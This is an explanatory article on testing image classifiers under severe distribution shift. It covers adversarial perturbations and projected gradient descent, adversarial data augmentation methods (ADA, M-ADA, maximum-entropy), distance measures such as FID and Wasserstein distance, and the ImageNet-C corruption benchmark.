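# Generating severe distribution shifts to test the robustness of image classifiers

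## What a severe distribution shift is and what a test of one needs

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "giant panda" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn from labelled photographs. They tend to do well on new photographs of the same sort and worse on other sorts of pictures, including many that people recognise at a glance. Researchers measure this weakness by making unusual pictures and counting the classifier's mistakes. The hard part is making pictures that differ greatly from the training photographs but still have an obvious right answer.

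A photograph of a panda can be compared with three other images. The first is the same photograph after an adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels computed to raise a particular classifier's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, in whichever direction increased the network's error. A person doesn't notice the change, but the network's answer went from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. The second is the photograph with heavy random noise, like a picture taken in the dark. The third is a black-and-white sketch of a panda. ImageNet-Sketch, the test set that *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced, has 50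 such drawings for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

The size of a change to an image does not determine how much it harms a classifier's accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) measured how far noise and adversarial changes move one panda photograph, treating each image as a list of numbers and taking the straight-line distance between lists. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 typically moved the photograph by 31.4, and the classifier answered "miniature poodle" for only 0.1% of the noisy copies. An adversarial change caused an error at a distance of 0.189, about 166 times closer.

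### Covariate shift

Write the classifier as $f$ and its adjustable parameters as $\theta$. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label $y$ for image $x$. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. The target behind that average is what Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as the risk, the expected loss over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled images:

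$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[L(\theta, x, y)]$$

A low risk shows only that a classifier performs well on $\mathcal{D}$. The source domain is the distribution of images that the classifier trained on, or from which a tester makes the test images. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the test distribution.

Robustness tests need a particular kind, covariate shift, in which the images change but the correct label for any given image does not. With $X$ for the image and $Y$ for the label, *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition:

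$$P_{\text{test}}(X) \neq P_{\text{train}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X)$$

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then meets only cartoons.

The equation on the right makes it possible to score the classifier's answers. When someone adds noise to a panda photograph, the noisy copy usually keeps the original label without anyone checking it. Ford and colleagues state this as an assumption. If the noise has buried the panda, the assumption is false, and the classifier is marked wrong for failing to find something that is no longer there. If a pasted patch hides the panda and shows a bicycle, "bicycle" may be the better answer, but it counts as an error. Both cases raise the error rate without measuring the classifier's robustness.

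The equation in the definition can't be applied to sketches if the training set has none, because $P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X)$ is then undefined at a sketch. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by assuming a single labelling rule that covers both sets of images. For everyday objects, that rule is effectively what people would call the thing in the picture. So the claim that an image kept its label is a claim about how people would name the object, which no calculation on the pixels can settle.

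### Two scales of severity

One way to measure the severity of a shift is by the distance between the old and new distributions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) names several candidate distances from statistics, as well as a shortcut that is easy to compute, the model's expected loss on the new distribution minus its expected loss on the old one. But this difference depends on the model as well as the shift, so a perfectly robust classifier would show no difference on any shift, however large.

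For images the most familiar distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It compares two sets of images, never two single images. A trained network turns every image into a list of features. The method then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features in each set, and compares these summaries:

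$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Heusel and colleagues used FID to grade image generators, but their check of the metric is also directly relevant to testing robustness. They added increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles and swirling to images, and FID rose steadily as each distortion increased.

FID can use features from a network other than the original one, and a common choice now is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. They are trained on captioned images from the web to make the two lists close for matching pairs and far apart for mismatched ones, so the closeness of the lists measures how well an image and a text match.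 CLIP can also classify an image by comparing it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a panda", and choosing the best match. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) used a CLIP-trained network to compute FID against LAION, a huge and largely unfiltered collection of web images. Their own distorted test images scored about 70, and those of ImageNet-C, an older set of corrupted photographs, scored about 40.

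That comparison is fair evidence that one set is further from LAION than the other. The number 70 alone means little, since FID depends on the network and the sample size. FID can also miss differences entirely. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives an example of two distinct sets with the same mean and covariance, and so an FID of zero. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that networks trained for recognition learn to ignore texture and sharpness, which many corruptions alter. Using CLIP instead doesn't solve this problem. FID did respond to blur, so the insensitivity can't be total, but a low value is weak evidence that a shift is small.

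The other scale uses the support of a distribution, roughly the set of images it can produce at all. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, define the intensity of a shift as the share of the test support that lies outside the training support:

$$\mathcal{I} = 1 - \frac{|\text{supp}(p_{\text{train}}) \cap \text{supp}(p_{\text{shift}})|}{|\text{supp}(p_{\text{shift}})|}$$

The shift is mild when the training data covers nine-tenths of the test support ($\mathcal{I} = 0.1$) and severe when it covers a twentieth ($\mathcal{I} = 0.95$). Nobody can compute $\mathcal{I}$ exactly from a finite set of photographs, so Friedman and Chowers instead use the average distance from each test image to its nearest training image. $\mathcal{I}$ also doesn't account for how often each image occurs, as they acknowledge, and it gives the same value to images just outside the training support as to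 images far beyond it.

Ye and colleagues combine the two ideas in a quantity they call diversity shift. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of image features in training and test, and let $\mathcal{S}$ contain the features that occur in only one of the two. Then

$$D_{\text{div}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

One measure of distribution shift is 0 when the training and test images share all their features and 1 when they share none. Estimating it involves training a network to tell training images from test images and examining the features that let it do so. A separate measure, correlation shift, covers features that appear in both sets but go with different labels, as when bamboo appears with pandas in the training images and with other animals in the test images.

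Overlap and distance can disagree, as they do for the adversarial panda. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts adversarial perturbation as a kind of distribution shift. This makes sense if shift is judged by overlap, because ordinary photography would hardly ever produce that exact pattern of pixels. But the shift is small if judged by distance, because the image has barely changed. It seems safest to call a shift severe only when the test images are of a kind that training lacked and also lie far from the training images.

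When a shift is so severe that the supports of the original and new domains don't overlap, learning theory's standard bound on a classifier's error in the new domain guarantees nothing. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) works through this bound, which in that case becomes the error in the original domain plus one plus a further term. Since an error rate can't exceed one anyway, the only way to find out how well the classifier does is to test it.

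### Average case and worst case

A tester also has to decide which altered images count. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish an average from a worst case. The average case concerns corruptions, programmed degradations such as noise, blur or fog that take no account of any one classifier. Corruption robustness is the classifier's accuracy averaged over a collection $C$ of them:

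$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Adversarial robustness concerns the worst change $\delta$ within a budget $b$:

$$P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le b\big)$$

The permitted versions of one image form a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed numerical distance of it, and a single wrong answer anywhere in the ball counts as a failure. (Hendrycks and Dietterich print this formula with the minimum over $\delta$ outside the probability. Read literally, that describes one perturbation shared by all images. Mądry and colleagues put the worst case inside the expectation, so that each image gets its own, and this is how the usual attacks work.)

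A classifier's error rate under random noise is related to the distance from the image to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues show this for a linear classifier, where the border between two labels is flat. Suppose it errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image when the noise has standard deviation 0.1. Its nearest error is then about 0.23 from the image, regardless of the number of pixels. A typical noisy copy is much further away, at $0.1\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pixel values, or 5.54 for the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. For these images, a 1% error rate therefore implies an error more than twenty times closer than the typical noisy copy. Real networks follow this relation fairly well, which explains much of the difference between the panda's 31.4 and 0.189.

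A model's adversarial robustness score still can't replace its corruption robustness score, or vice versa. Ford's argument applies to Gaussian noise and doesn't extend to sketches, and *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) notes that adversarial and corruption robustness do not necessarily transfer to each other. Recent models have trouble with both. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) found two open vision-language models clearly vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that industry-scale models had limited robustness to common ones.

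### Making images to test, and making them to train

The same methods can generate images for testing a classifier or for training it. Mądry and colleagues combine both uses in one formula, in which an inner step finds the change to an image that most raises the loss, and an outer step adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to lower that loss. The inner step is enough to produce a test, and adding the outer step makes it a training method, which is what many inventors of image generators wanted.

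Once a classifier has been trained on a kind of image, its score on that kind is no longer evidence of how it handles unfamiliar images. Goodfellow and colleagues' network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images before it was trained on such images and 17.9% afterward. The lower error rate shows a real gain against that attack, but not how the network would handle a kind of image it hadn't been trained on.

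Some researchers generate images only to test classifiers. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) generated altered chest X-rays and mammograms to simulate changes such as a different scanner or patient population. Testing on these images predicted performance on real shifted data better than testing with the usual brightness and contrast changes, which can make a model look more robust than it is.

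Keeping a test out of training used to depend on researchers' voluntary cooperation. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to say so if they did. This works when people choose their training images, but not for web-trained models, which learn from very large, lightly filtered collections of internet images. The web already contains many noisy and blurred pictures, as Li and colleagues show with examples from LAION, and it contains drawings too. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes training CLIP only on 57 million natural images filtered from LAION. This model did significantly worse than the original CLIP on sketches, paintings and other renditions, so much of the original's success on them came from having trained on such pictures. ImageNet-Sketch is still used, though, for instance in *Textual Response-Aware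 Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) observes that a model may overfit a fixed set of test images, but that an ideal adversarial attack would avoid this problem because it is computed separately for each model.

### Four requirements

A useful test of severe shift has to meet four requirements:

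1. The shift is large. Training barely covered this kind of image, and the images lie well away from what it did cover.
2. The label survives, so that a person would still give the answer on the marking sheet.
3. The images are new to the model being scored. The same image can be new to one model and familiar to another.
4. The tester knows the strength of the shift on a stated scale. Otherwise there is no telling whether a model failed early or late.

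The three pandas do unevenly against this list.

| | Large shift | Label survives | New to the model | Strength known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial panda | No | Yes | Yes, unless it trained on such images | Yes, the budget $b$ |
| Panda in heavy noise | Yes | Until the noise hides the animal | Not to a web-trained model | Yes, the noise level |
| Sketch of a panda | Yes | Yes | Only if training had no drawings | No |

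Heavy noise can meet all four requirements for a classifier trained on clean ImageNet photographs, but none of these images meets all four for a web-trained model.

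## Why adversarial perturbations produce only small shifts

The adversarial panda fails only the first of the four requirements, because the shift is too small. Raising the limit on the perturbation doesn't fix this, because the search method also keeps adversarial images close to the originals. The search is local and adjusts pixel values individually, so it is poorly suited to changes such as turning a photograph into a sketch.

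### Gradient ascent inside a norm ball

The standard attack, projected gradient descent, carries out the inner step of Mądry and colleagues' formula: it holds the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The attacker chooses a limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to any pixel value and a smaller step size $\alpha$, and then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is a list with one number per pixel value, and each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly.
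2. Raise every value with a positive gradient by $\alpha$, and lower every value with a negative gradient by $\alpha$.
3. If a value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, or outside the range from black to full brightness, move it back to the nearest permitted value.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the third step,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

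The second step ignores how large each gradient is. For a small change $\delta$, the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for value $i$. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and is as large as the perturbation limit allows.

This sum also explains why attacks can succeed while changing each pixel only slightly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the gradients have an average size of 0.001, and every value changes by 8/255, or about 0.031. If the loss kept rising at the same rate, it would rise by $0.031 \times 150{,}528 \times 0.001 \approx 4.7$. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label, so that probability would fall to less than a hundredth of its former value.

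### How far 8/255 reaches

ImageNet-C images have this size in the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The point of the norm ball furthest from the original is an image in which every value has changed by the full 8/255. Its straight-line distance from the original is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 12.2$$

The limit on ImageNet can be even lower. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit of 8/255 for CIFAR's small images but only 4/255 for ImageNet, which halves the distance to 6.1.

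Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.38 moves the image much further, by about $0.38 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 147$. Clipping values that fall below black or above full brightness reduces this distance to about 123 for a mid-grey image and 103 for one that is entirely black or white. These distances are still eight to ten times the adversarial maximum.

Before clipping, the ratio depends only on the noise's standard deviation and the limit per value, not on image size, because both distances grow with the square root of the number of values. The ImageNet-C code for 64-pixel images, which the Python library yamle reproduces, has five noise settings, with standard deviations from 0.04 to 0.18. The attack's limit is 0.031 per value, so before clipping even the mildest noise typically moves an image further than the attack is allowed to, and the strongest moves it nearly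 six times as far as the attack can.

Distance is a poor guide to severity, though. If a white square 100 pixels wide on a black background moves three pixels to the right, three columns of pixels on one side turn black and three on the other turn white. This changes 600 pixels, or 1,800 values, by 1 each, so the distance is $\sqrt{1{,}800} \approx 42$. That is more than three times the attack's limit, but a person might not notice the change. If the image has black and white stripes four pixels wide, a four-pixel shift flips every pixel and gives the largest possible distance, 388.

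Classifiers can also fail after a barely visible change that nobody designed to fool them. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier, trained on noisy images, on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The published ImageNet-C files were JPEG-compressed after the noise was added, a change that people find hard to see. The classifier got 57% of images right when Ford and colleagues added the noise directly, but 10% on the published files.

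So a distance of 12 doesn't prove that the shift is mild. The images that the ball excludes are better evidence that it is. The ball around the white square doesn't even contain the same square moved by one pixel, because that move changes some values by 1 and the limit is 0.031. The ball also excludes a new background, another pose or a drawing.

Enlarging the ball, however, lets the attack erase the object. With a limit of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same plain grey picture, because no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from mid-grey. That picture has no correct label, and any ball large enough to let black lines become white paper also contains it.

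### From single images to distributions

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) wanted classifiers that cope with new kinds of images, so in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* they limited how much the whole distribution could change and measured that change differently. Their method, adversarial data augmentation (ADA), generates training images for single-source domain generalisation, which means training on one domain to do well on others never seen in training.

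ADA uses Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand along a line, the distance between two distributions is the least effort needed to reshape one heap into the other, where moving a grain further takes more effort. For example, the first heap might have half its sand at 0 and half at 1, and the second might have half at 1 and half at 2. If the effort per unit of sand is half the squared distance it moves, moving everything one unit to the right takes 0.5. Leaving the sand at 1 in place and moving the rest from 0 to 2 takes 1. The first plan takes the least effort, so the distance is 0.5.

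The Wasserstein distance gives a usable number even when two collections have no images in common, as with photographs and sketches. Le and colleagues use a family of these distances, indexed by a number $p$. Setting $p = \infty$ limits the change to each image separately, which gives the norm ball as a special case. A finite $p$ limits the average change across the collection, so some images can change more if others change less.

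With a limit of 8/255, Le and colleagues' search cut one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 84.6% to 58.5% when the limit applied to each image, and to 12.9% when it applied to the average change across images ($p = 1$). The average limit made the attack stronger because it allowed larger changes to the images that were easiest to get misclassified. Even so, the search took at most 16 steps of 2/255, so no pixel value changed by more than 32/255.

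For ADA, the cost of turning one image into another depends on their features, the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. With $g(x)$ for the features of image $x$, it is

$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2^2 + \infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\}$$

The hope is that features reflect an image's content more closely than pixels do. For example, adding colour to a grey picture changes many pixel values but should leave the features nearly the same. The infinite term forbids any change to the recorded label, which the algorithm copies from the original image, but the procedure doesn't check whether a person would still agree with that label.

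Let $P_0$ be the source domain and $D_\theta$ the Wasserstein distance with this cost. ADA aims for the parameters that do best on the worst distribution within a distance $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta \ \sup_{P:\,D_\theta(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. Searching through all those distributions is impractical, so Volpi and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a charge of $\gamma$ per unit of distance. A high $\gamma$ corresponds to a small $\rho$. The problem then splits into a separate one for each training image $(x_0, y_0)$, which is to find the image $x$ that maximises

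$$\ell(\theta;(x,y_0)) - \gamma\, c_\theta\big((x,y_0),(x_0,y_0)\big)$$

In the digit experiments, the network trained for 100 steps. The algorithm then altered a sample of images with 15 steps of gradient ascent on this expression and added them to the training set with their original labels. It repeated this cycle up to four times and finally trained the network on the enlarged set.

### How far ADA moves the features

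A theorem in the same paper shows how short each of these moves is. Write $z_0$ for the original features, $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and $H$ for the matrix of its second derivatives. Assume that some image exists for every possible list of features, so that the search can choose the new features $z$ directly. It then maximises

$$\ell(z) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|z-z_0\|_2^2$$

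Let $d = z - z_0$ be the move. Near $z_0$ the loss is approximately $\ell(z_0) + G^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}d^\top H d$. Substituting this and setting the derivative to zero gives $G + Hd - \gamma d = 0$, and so

$$d = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(I - \frac{H}{\gamma}\right)^{-1} G$$

The move is therefore roughly the gradient divided by $\gamma$, with a correction for curvature. The theorem holds only if $\gamma$ exceeds a smoothness constant $L_1$, the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. In that case the penalty always curves downward more sharply than the loss can curve upward, and there is a single peak. If the gradient's length never exceeds $L_0$, the approximate move can't be longer than $L_0/(\gamma - L_1)$. (The assumption that every list of features is available fails for many networks, for instance those whose last hidden layer never outputs a negative number.)

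For example, a network with two labels and a single feature $z$ could give the correct label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that it classifies an image correctly when $z$ is above 0. An image at $z_0 = 2$ gets the correct label with a probability of 88.1%. At that point, the cross-entropy loss has a gradient of $-0.119$ and a second derivative of 0.105, and $L_1$ is 0.25.

| $\gamma$ | Move according to the formula | Best move, solved exactly | Probability of the correct label afterwards |
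|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 88.0% |
| 1 | −0.133 | −0.134 | 86.6% |
| 0.1 | +23.9 | −10.0 | 0.03% |

The image must move a distance of 2 before the network misclassifies it. At $\gamma = 1$ it moves only about a fifteenth of that distance, and the network still classifies it correctly with almost the same confidence. In this example, no $\gamma$ above 0.25 produces an error.

In the last row, $\gamma$ is below $L_1$, so the formula has the wrong sign and gives a move that would lower the loss. The true optimum is at $z = -8$, deep in the region where the network predicts the other label, but the image would still enter the training set under its original one. It might be a strange but legitimate picture of the original object, a picture of something else, or a picture of nothing, and the mathematics no longer gives any reason to expect one over the others. With other starting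 points, a low $\gamma$ can also produce several peaks, and gradient ascent may then stop at a minor one.

### The limit, the search and the pixels

ADA's results suggest that the explicit limit, whether a norm ball or a penalty, is not the only thing that keeps the shifts small. Volpi and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with values of $\gamma$ from 10,000 down to 0.000001, where the penalty almost disappears. After one round, accuracy on SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from photographs, ranged from 28.4% to 33.1% with no clear trend. If the penalty had been the main thing keeping the images close to the originals, making it ten billion times weaker should have had some visible effect, though accuracy is only a rough indicator of how far the images moved.

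One possible reason is that the search is local. Gradient ascent starts at the original image and uses only the slope at the current point, which is almost zero wherever the network is confident. In the one-feature example, an image at $z = 6$ gets the correct label with a probability of 99.75%, and its gradient is about 0.0025. Even with no penalty, fifteen steps of size 1 would move it by only about 0.04. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient avoid this problem, but many of them are designed to find the nearest error. Le and colleagues' search stops as soon as the label changes, then repeatedly halves its last step to find an error as close to the border as possible. This is useful for measuring how small a change can fool a classifier, but a test of severe shift needs large changes.

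Searching over pixels is a separate cause, and removing the limit or taking more steps doesn't address it. Moving an object or redrawing it in ink means changing thousands of pixel values together in a particular pattern. Gradient ascent is unlikely to find that pattern, because many unstructured changes raise the loss sooner. Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Improving Diversity with Adversarially Learned Transformations for Domain Generalization* that additive pixel methods can guarantee robustness only to small perturbations, and they search over the weights of an image-transforming network instead.

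These causes call for different remedies. A tester can relax the limit by changing one number, and can make the search less local by taking more steps or starting from a different point. But turning a photograph into a sketch probably requires searching over something other than pixels.

### Attempts to push further

ADA was designed to let images change visibly while keeping their content. It uses the penalty from *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017), which was concerned with imperceptible attacks, but applies it to features instead of pixels. In a direct comparison, the feature version did better on unseen domains than the pixel version. In the NIPS reviews of the ADA paper (2018), one reviewer asked whether features are meaningful early in training, when the network has hardly learned anything, and another asked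 what the feature constraint added.

Small moves can also add up, because later rounds can start from images that earlier rounds altered. In the one-feature example with $\gamma = 1$, four rounds would take the image from 2 to about 1.33, a third of the way to an error, if the network stayed the same throughout. In practice, the network changes because it trains between rounds. Extra rounds helped a little in Volpi and colleagues' experiments. Averaged over all eleven values of $\gamma$, accuracy on house numbers was 28.3% with plain training, 29.6% after one round and 33.1% after four.

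Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, agreed that ADA's constraint severely limits how far the images travel. Their method, M-ADA, adds a reward for leaving the source domain. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because this one learned from source images, it should rebuild familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error serves as a measure of strangeness. The search maximises

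$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{const}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{relax}}$$

where the first term is the classification loss, the second is ADA's feature distance and the third is the rebuilding error. The third term pushes the image away from the source in pixels, while the second holds its features in place.

Qiao and colleagues also measured the shift directly. The Wasserstein distance between the source images and the generated ones was 0.032 without the new term and 0.078 with it, about 2.4 times as large. This is good evidence that larger shifts were possible than ADA's original method produced, but it doesn't establish that 0.078 is a large shift. To judge that, one would want the distance from MNIST to real house numbers on the same scale.

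Ablations of M-ADA (experiments that remove one component at a time) fit the idea that the explicit limit was not the main obstacle. The full method averaged 59.5% accuracy on four unseen sets of digits. Accuracy fell to 58.7% without the feature constraint and to 55.4% without the reconstruction reward. It also fell when the researchers raised $\beta$ beyond its best value, which they attributed to images landing too far from the source.

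Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, tried another extra term. They too held that ADA's adversarial loss can't produce large shifts, and they added the entropy of the network's prediction,

$$h(\theta;x) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of label $i$. Entropy is zero when the network is certain and highest when it spreads its probability evenly over the labels. The search maximises the loss plus $\beta h$, minus the same penalty as before. The argument for this comes from information theory. Images that the network can't compress well should be far from its training data, and the entropy of the predicted label is a lower bound on the relevant quantity, which is too hard to compute itself.

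In the one-feature example, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, the settings from Zhao and colleagues' digit experiments, the image moves from 2 to about 0.48 in a single round. This is eleven times as far as with ADA, but the network still classifies the image correctly. Entropy peaks at the border between the two labels, so the entropy term pulls images toward the border and would pull them back if they went past it. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper (2020) similarly objected that networks can be confidently wrong, and that a term favouring uncertain points won't find those cases. Another reviewer asked whether the "hardness" of the new images could be measured.

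Even so, average accuracy over four network designs on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, rose from 71.0% with standard training to 75.1% with ADA and 80.5% with the entropy term. Accuracy rose by 25% on three kinds of noise and on glass blur, but fell slightly on fog, brightness and contrast. Zhao and colleagues trace the gains mainly to high frequencies, meaning fine detail that varies from one pixel to the next. One would expect this if the search had produced mostly fine-grained changes and few broad ones.

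### Small perturbations and large noise

Ford and colleagues argue instead that a small perturbation can be informative about a large shift. They conclude from the link between errors under noise and nearby errors that both are the same phenomenon, and that an adversarial example is the closest point of the region where the classifier errs. If that region's border were flat, the "miniature poodle" error nearest to the panda image would be at a distance of 0.246, so the one the attack found at 0.189 needs no special explanation.

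The argument has a version that doesn't assume a flat border. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image, and suppose that the classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half. Then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $\mu$ of the area to its left. For the earlier case of a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound is again 0.23. At least half of all noisy copies are that close to an error, and this is true of every possible classifier. Hence no one can make a classifier robust to small perturbations of noisy images without also making it very accurate on noise.

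Training experiments support the link in both directions. Adversarial training improved accuracy under noise, and training on noise moderately improved robustness to attacks. Several published defences that had turned out to fail against attacks didn't help with noise either, so testing them on noise would have easily revealed the problem. The one exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small perturbations better but did not improve on noise.

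The objection is persuasive for noise, but some other corruptions show the opposite effect. On the strongest contrast corruption, adversarial training cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. Training an ImageNet network on noise raised its accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered its accuracy on fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. Zhao and colleagues' method also did worse on fog and contrast. Training on changes to individual pixels seems to help with corruptions that resemble those changes and can hurt with corruptions that alter the whole image smoothly.

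### What accuracy on new domains can reveal

Apart from one measurement of distance in M-ADA, the evidence on the size of these shifts is indirect. Researchers train a classifier on the generated images and test it on real domains that it wasn't trained on. If the generated images were very different from the source, the classifier should perform better on domains that are also very different from the source.

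In the usual digit experiment, a classifier is trained on 10,000 MNIST images and tested on four other datasets: SVHN and SYN, which both resemble signs and house numbers; MNIST-M, which puts MNIST digits on new backgrounds; and USPS, another set of handwritten digits much like MNIST. The table gives the average accuracy over these four datasets. The results for Volpi and colleagues' method are for four rounds at $\gamma = 1$.

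| Reported by | Plain training | ADA | Extended method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volpi and colleagues | 50.7% | 53.2% | |
| Qiao and colleagues | 49.3% | 54.6% | 59.5% (M-ADA) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 52.9% | 55.5% | 58.7% (maximum entropy) |
| Gokhale and colleagues | 53.5% | 54.6% | 59.5% (M-ADA) |

In the first three rows, ADA gains between 2.5 and 5.3 percentage points, a modest improvement and clearly less than the extended methods achieve. The last row shows a gain of only 1.1 points, but its figures for ADA and M-ADA are identical to Qiao and colleagues' on every target, while its figure for plain training is different.

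ADA does somewhat better on PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Gokhale and colleagues trained on one style at a time and tested on the other three. Average accuracy was 54.3% with plain training and 58.7% with ADA. For networks trained on photographs, ADA raised accuracy on sketches from 29.1% to 35.9%. These networks still misclassified almost two-thirds of the sketches, so training on ADA's images fell far short of preparing them for that shift.

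These figures measure the size of a shift only indirectly, because accuracy on a target also depends on the direction in which the generated images moved and on the training procedure. For example, turning every digit bright green would be a large change but could teach the network nothing about house numbers. Removing M-ADA's special training schedule, while keeping its way of generating images, lowered the digit average from 59.5% to 58.6%.

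Distance and accuracy can even move in opposite directions. Ford and colleagues trained networks on tiny adversarial changes, which improved their accuracy on noise many times larger, so a gain on a distant target doesn't require distant training images. In Volpi and colleagues' main runs, ADA lowered accuracy on USPS, the target closest to MNIST, from 78.9% to 76.8%. Volpi and colleagues suggest that training for the worst case neglects domains close to the training domain.

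A tester who wants to know how large a shift a generator produces should therefore measure the images themselves. The tester should compute the distance from the source to the generated set and compare it with the distances from the source to a few real domains, using the same features and sample size for each measurement.

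## How classifiers fare under severe corruption

Corruptions such as noise and blur can change an image far more than a standard adversarial attack can. The best-known collection of them is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. Scores on it have improved greatly since then, but it is harder to tell how much of that improvement would carry over to other corruptions.

### ImageNet-C

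Hendrycks and Dietterich started with ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which classifiers don't train on, and applied 15 corruptions to each.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of these corruptions imitate effects seen in real photographs. Shot noise arises because light comes in discrete particles, glass blur looks like a view through frosted glass, and elastic distortion stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every photograph and 3.75 million images in total. Where possible, the program also varies the corruption within a level, for instance by generating a new fog cloud for each image.

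The summary score is mean corruption error (mCE), which expresses a classifier's errors on corrupted images as a percentage of those made by AlexNet, a network from 2012. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scored 76.7. It had improved more on clean images, where its error rate was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that corruption caused, they found almost no change from AlexNet to the ResNets.

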